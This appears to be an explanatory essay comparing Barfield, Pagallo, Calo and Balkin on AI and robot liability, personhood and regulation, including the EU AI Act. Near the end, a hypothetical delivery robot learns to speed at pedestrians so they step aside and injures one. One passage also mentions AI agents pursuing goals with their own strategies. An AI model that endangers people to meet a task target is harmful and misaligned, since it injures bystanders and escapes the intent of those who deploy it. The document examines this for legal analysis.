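In the IEET interview, Barfield wanted government and industry to keep funding human enhancement. He preferred open-source software to proprietary platforms so that outsiders could improve devices in ways their makers had not planned. He also wanted safety rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulated many of these products as medical devices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated the radio frequencies they used. He expected technical societies and legislators to add more rules.

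Open software would make it easier for independent experts to find faults, but it complicates liability. Barfield and Williams note that a manufacturer may not be responsible for harm if someone else altered the product after it left the factory. A patient who installed a volunteer's improvement could therefore lose a claim against the company and have nobody else worth suing. Barfield and Williams also point out that people who implant devices in themselves bypass the FDA's system for protecting the public.

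Although Barfield supported enhancement, he told the IEET that humanity's technological descendants might have values alien to ours, and that the unpredictability of enhanced, networked minds, combined with AI, was a possible existential threat. He called for public debate about the direction humanity should take, but he did not say what finding would justify stopping a project. A policy of continued funding needs such a limit if the threat is real.

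### Does the law really lag behind?

Barfield says in *Cyber-Humans* that laws have often lagged behind technological breakthroughs, and many writers agree. An essay in The Bridge (2018) quotes Larry Downes's view that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that a race is a good description. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) she observes that most new technology gives the law nothing to catch up with, since killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or an advanced device. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, identifies four kinds of legal problem that technological change can cause. Barfield's examples include all of them:

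| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A new activity may need its own rule | Advertisements sent to the brain |
| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Whether altering an implant by radio is battery |
| A rule covers too much or too little | Disability law and the superhuman arm |
| The reason for a rule no longer holds | Protection against self-incrimination, if it assumes that a suspect must speak to reveal a memory |

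Most of these problems would arise even if technology advanced slowly. The mismatch in disability law, for instance, depends on how good artificial arms become, not on how fast they improve.

Rapid change matters more when a statute contains a fixed technical limit. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A developer that now uses a tenth of that amount and doubles it every year would pass the limit in a little over three years. The Act lets the European Commission change the limit. That power fits Bennett Moses's argument that careful drafting cannot keep a statute suitable for every future technology, so agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules.

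Others see more danger in legislating too early. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that special rules for new technologies tend to be brittle and to protect established companies, and that the general tools of judge-made law work better. This argument is persuasive for many ordinary accidents but less so for brain implants, because courts usually award compensation after an injury, and money may not restore an altered memory. Requiring clinical studies before a company sells an implant can prevent some of that harm.

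Joshua Fairfield is more optimistic about lawmakers. In *Runaway Technology*, he argues that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it. The AI Act offers some support for this view. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces. European legislators dealt with part of Barfield's advertising example before such advertising existed. However, an advertisement that merely made someone buy a different soft drink would probably not cause enough harm to be banned.

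Other parts of the Act show how long a statute can take to have effect. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Barfield was right to give technical societies a role, but relying on them can add to the delay.

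The United States has no comparable federal statute. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but by late 2026 none had become law. Until one does, an American injured by an AI system has to rely mainly on state law and existing court doctrines.

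## How do his positions compare with those of Pagallo, Calo and Balkin?

None of the four scholars asks legislators to make today's AI systems full legal persons. They differ over how much existing law has to change and what a court should examine first when something goes wrong. Barfield would start with the machine's code and feedback loops, while Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, would start with the people who use it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks robots warrant systematic changes in the law and a new federal agency. Ugo Pagallo wants governments to test new arrangements, such as a fund attached to a robot, before adopting permanent rules.

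Barfield has much closer links with Pagallo than with the other two. They have produced books together, Barfield cites Pagallo on malfunction liability, and Pagallo cites their 2018 handbook. Barfield and Barfield cite an article on autonomous driving that Calo co-wrote, and compare their specialised court with Calo's proposed agency. There is no similar evidence that Barfield has engaged with Balkin. The Barfields' discussion of liability does not cite Balkin, and the references to him in the 2025 *Research Handbook* are in a chapter on consumer law that Barfield did not write. Readers therefore have to infer any disagreement between Barfield and Balkin from their separate writings.

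### Pagallo's accountable agents

Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, describes a status for robots between legal person and mere tool, which many people assume are the only options. He calls a robot with this status an *accountable agent*. It can make contracts that create rights and obligations, usually for someone else, without being a legal person, whereas a tool can only make its owner or maker responsible for damage.

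Pagallo was responding to a debate in Europe. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, and in April 2018 a group of AI experts opposed the idea in an open letter. Pagallo thinks people on both sides confused accountability with personhood. He points out that the European Union itself acted in law for almost two decades before it had legal personality.

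Pagallo's model comes from ancient Rome, where a slave was legally a thing but might run a business. The head of a household could give a slave a *peculium*, a sum of money or property to trade with. As a rule, a creditor could recover from the master only up to the value of this fund, so traders knew what they could claim and masters did not risk everything they owned. In his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo discussed a modern version, the *digital peculium*, a fund attached to a robot to pay for the losses it causes. In the 2018 paper he applies the idea to shared self-driving cars. A fund built into the system could compensate road accident victims, as public funds do in countries such as Italy.

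The best objection is that such arrangements would protect owners at the expense of victims. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people would use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability, and that a robot with no money could violate people's rights without anyone being held responsible. Pagallo replies that this is a reason to reject personhood, but not accountability. He considers it an empirical question whether funds, registers or compulsory insurance would leave victims unpaid, and he wants governments to answer it with trials like those in Japan, which has had special zones for testing robots among the public since 2003. He also wants jurisdictions to learn from one another, as American states have done with their different laws on self-driving cars.

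His reply works better for personhood than for the fund. A fund that limits what the owner has to pay protects the owner whatever the robot's legal status. A trial can show how often the money runs out, but legislators still have to decide who should bear the loss when it does.

A more recent argument supports Pagallo on personhood but raises a similar difficulty. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating AI agents. She observes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as companies and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. A digital peculium would also need such a person, because someone has to put money into it.

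Pagallo thinks that treating robots purely as tools can also be unfair to owners. Suppose a dealer's AI system offers a €30,000 car for €300, and the buyer must have realised this was a mistake. Pagallo finds it hard to accept that the dealer should be unable to cancel the sale. But many legal systems already let a seller cancel when the buyer knew of the mistake, so a court could often reach his result without giving the robot any new status.

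Pagallo's latest work focuses more on legislators than on robots. In *Three paradigms in the legal governance of AI*, Pagallo (2025) examines whether any country's AI legislation could be a model for the rest of the world. He considers three sources of influence: power, as when a law has effects outside the territory of the state that passed it; convenience, which includes drafting a law so that it stays useful as technology changes; and prestige, which a legal system can earn by protecting fundamental rights well. A single legal system can have all three. Barfield's chapter in the same volume concentrates on computing, so the two co-editors now approach legislation differently.

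### Calo's case for treating robots differently

Calo thinks lawyers should ask what distinguishes a new technology from earlier ones. In Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, he identifies three such features of robots:

- **Embodiment.** Robots combine software with the ability to cause physical harm. American courts have generally refused to make software companies pay in tort for purely financial losses, so someone whose word processor loses a manuscript would hardly think of suing. They have not given companies the same protection when faulty software injures people.
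- **Emergence.** Robots can solve problems in useful ways that nobody predicted. Calo prefers this word to "autonomy" because he sees little benefit in pretending that today's robots have intentions.
- **Social valence.** People react to robots as if they were alive. In Iraq, a soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue one. American courts often compensate people who are hurt while rescuing another person but not those who are hurt while rescuing their possessions, and a robot fits neither category well.

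Calo calls a technology legally exceptional if it requires a systematic change in laws or institutions to preserve or rebalance existing values. He suggests several changes that robots might require. Legislators could create a minor offence of putting a dangerous robot into use, which would apply if harm occurred, even if nobody intended it. In tort cases, courts might rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk, as environmental regulators do. He also thinks the law may need a category halfway between person and object.

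This puts him further from existing doctrine than Barfield, and he identifies a weakness in *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that others hope to use. It allows a jury to infer negligence, but traditionally the claimant must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. If several robots from different makers help to treat a hospital patient, perhaps nobody had exclusive control.

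In 2014, Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. In the United States, separate agencies deal with drones, driverless cars and surgical robots, and each has to develop its own technical knowledge. When drivers blamed Toyota's software for sudden acceleration, the Department of Transportation had to bring in engineers from NASA. The commission would assist other agencies, help develop technical standards, and advise prosecutors and courts. It could also coordinate insurance or a register of robots.

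The commission would therefore differ from Barfield's specialised court more than the Barfields' comparison suggests. The court would decide disputes after someone had been hurt, while the commission could help to set standards beforehand and advise any court that needed help. The commission would also avoid the need to decide which cases belong in a special court. Both proposals draw support from *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016), which concludes that judges on the whole have poor and increasingly outdated ideas about robots.

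A sceptic of special rules for new technology, such as Gregory Dickinson in *Law Proofing the Future*, could object that a dedicated agency is likely to make too many such rules. Calo could reply that his commission would mostly advise other bodies, and that its advice might prevent clumsy rules. That reply would be weaker if the commission also ran a compulsory register or insurance scheme.

### Balkin's answer to Calo

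Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, admires Calo's article but rejects the idea that a technology has "essential qualities" to which the law must respond. He writes that thirty years earlier, people might have said a mobile phone was essentially a device for making calls outside the home, but its users have since found so many other uses for it that the word "phone" is out of date.

Balkin applies the same reasoning to Calo's features. Physical injury seems central to robotics partly because judges had already limited liability for financial losses caused by software. Unpredictable behaviour interests lawyers because existing law has no easy way to decide who is responsible for it. In both cases, he argues, the legal problem comes from how a technology interacts with the laws and habits already in place.

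Balkin proposes the *substitution effect* in place of Calo's social valence. People let robots and AI systems stand in for humans or animals, but only for some purposes and often only when it suits them. Balkin expects owners to claim the credit when a system creates something valuable and to stress its unpredictability when it causes harm. Barfield asks who should own what an AI system makes and who should pay for the harm it causes, but he usually treats these as separate questions. Balkin's point is useful because courts may hear opposite arguments from the same company on the two questions.

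The disagreement between Calo and Balkin has become smaller. Even in 2015, Calo wrote that the possibilities a technology creates matter more to the law than its precise architecture. His 2025 book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, proposes four steps for analysing a technology:

1. Define the technology and identify what is new and not merely accidental about it.
2. Assess its effects on people, communities and institutions.
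3. Analyse its effects on the law against stated values.
4. Recommend changes that someone has the power to make.

In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Justin Hendrix about the book, Calo says that technology and society shape each other, and that he is not an exceptionalist in the sense of thinking technology differs from other social facts. He gives the example of Nevada's early law on driverless cars, which lawmakers based on Google's vehicle. Their definition also covered ordinary cars with features such as adaptive cruise control, and the state had to start again. Balkin could have used the same example to argue against the idea that technologies have essential qualities.

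Calo still looks for stable features as part of his first step. Gervais (2026), in *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law*, praises Calo's method but says some readers may want more about power and inequality, which are closer to Balkin's concerns. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin proposed laws for the people and companies that operate algorithms, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws were for robots. Operators would owe their customers good faith and fair dealing. They would also have a duty not to push the harms of their algorithms onto the public, as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

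### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. If a company could replace its writers with a program that has no intentions, it might escape liability altogether. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways to prevent this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also apply an *objective standard*, which measures conduct against what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant was thinking.

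Ayres and Balkin apply this to a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. A court would ask whether the model's designers chose training data carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output and warned users. Users would have to take reasonable care before publishing the model's output.

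Calo had earlier criticised a similar proposal to treat software as if it had intentions. He said that doing so sometimes helps the law achieve its goals and sometimes hinders it, and that the proposal included no way to tell which. Ayres and Balkin offer one. Courts ask what a human speaker believed partly because a stricter test might frighten people into silence. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened, but the company behind it can be, and might respond by blocking accurate statements about politicians as well as false ones.

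Gervais and Nay (2026) think Ayres and Balkin are too quick to deny that AI has intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, they draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Like Pagallo, they would do this without making AI a legal person. The practical difference may be small, since Ayres and Balkin already allow courts to attribute intentions to a program.

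According to *Law-Following AI*, the modern legal system assumes that its commands are always addressed to human beings, and AI agents may challenge that assumption. Balkin's approach depends on it. But even if legislators required AI agents to obey the law directly, the legislators would still need a human or a company to pay when an agent disobeyed.

### The four positions side by side

| | Barfield | Pagallo | Calo | Balkin |
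|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is new about AI? | Algorithms make decisions that people used to make | Machines can negotiate and make contracts | Robots combine physical force, unpredictability and social presence | People substitute machines for other people |
| Must doctrine change? | Mostly no, except for computing devices in the body | Perhaps, after trials | Yes, in several areas | Mostly by extending familiar objective standards |
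| Who should decide? | Courts, including a specialised one | Legislators who learn from trials and from one another | Existing institutions, with an expert agency to help | Existing courts and legislators |
| Should AI be a legal person? | He does not call for it | Not for now | Not now, though a halfway category may be needed | Not now, so people answer for what it does |
| Machine or people? | The machine first | People, with money attached to the machine | Both | People |

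Focusing on machines and focusing on people are more similar in practice than they look. A court needs evidence about a language model's filters and tests to decide whether its designers took reasonable care, and Barfield wants the same kind of evidence. He examines a system largely to find out who was at fault.

Balkin's work still suggests a good objection to starting with the machine, which is that the most important mistake may have been the decision to use it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, let software accuse people of fraud with no human involved, and an expert could have studied the code without learning why officials had allowed that. Barfield could reply that his model of the system includes human decision-makers, and that a diagram showing where a human check was missing would lead a court to the officials responsible.

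### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Calo discusses an owner who sends a robot to deliver a package and finds that it has hurt someone in an unexpected way. Suppose, for example, that a restaurant's delivery robot learns that people step aside when it speeds up towards them. A pedestrian fails to notice the robot and breaks a leg. Neither the restaurant nor the manufacturer predicted that the robot would learn to speed up towards people.

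**Calo** sees this as the hard case. He told Gigaom (2017) that the victim of a driverless car crash can sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but that a truly unexpected injury might leave "a victim with no perpetrator". He would consider rules that depend less on foreseeability, perhaps supported by insurance. But courts often require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Anyone who sends a heavy machine along a pavement can foresee that it might hit someone, even if the robot's tactic was a surprise.

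**Pagallo** could treat the robot as an ordinary source of damage and apply existing liability rules, or give the pedestrian a claim on the robot's fund. If the fund held €50,000 and the injury cost €80,000, the pedestrian would be €30,000 short unless the law let them recover the rest from the restaurant.

**Barfield** would want to know whether the sensors detected the pedestrian and whether the designers had limited the robot's speed near people. If that evidence was missing, he would let the pedestrian try to prove a defect from circumstantial evidence. His control theory would be less helpful if the robot's only target was a short delivery time, because the robot was meeting that target when it hit the pedestrian.

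**Balkin** would compare the robot with a human courier. If a courier knocked someone over while hurrying to deliver a meal, the restaurant would normally be liable as the employer, even if it had chosen and trained the courier carefully. Ayres and Balkin say that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower a person's duty of care. Their rule would close the gap that Phillip Morgan found in employers' liability when an AI system replaces a worker.

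But Ayres and Balkin do not make clear how far the comparison goes. They say people should be responsible when the risks of using AI lead to harm, which suggests the restaurant should pay even if it was careful. Elsewhere they require only reasonable care from those who design and use AI, and under that rule the pedestrian would have to prove that someone was careless. The stricter rule would be better for the pedestrian, who could claim from the restaurant without explaining how the robot learned its tactic. The restaurant could then use the technical evidence Barfield asks for to try to recover the money from the manufacturer.
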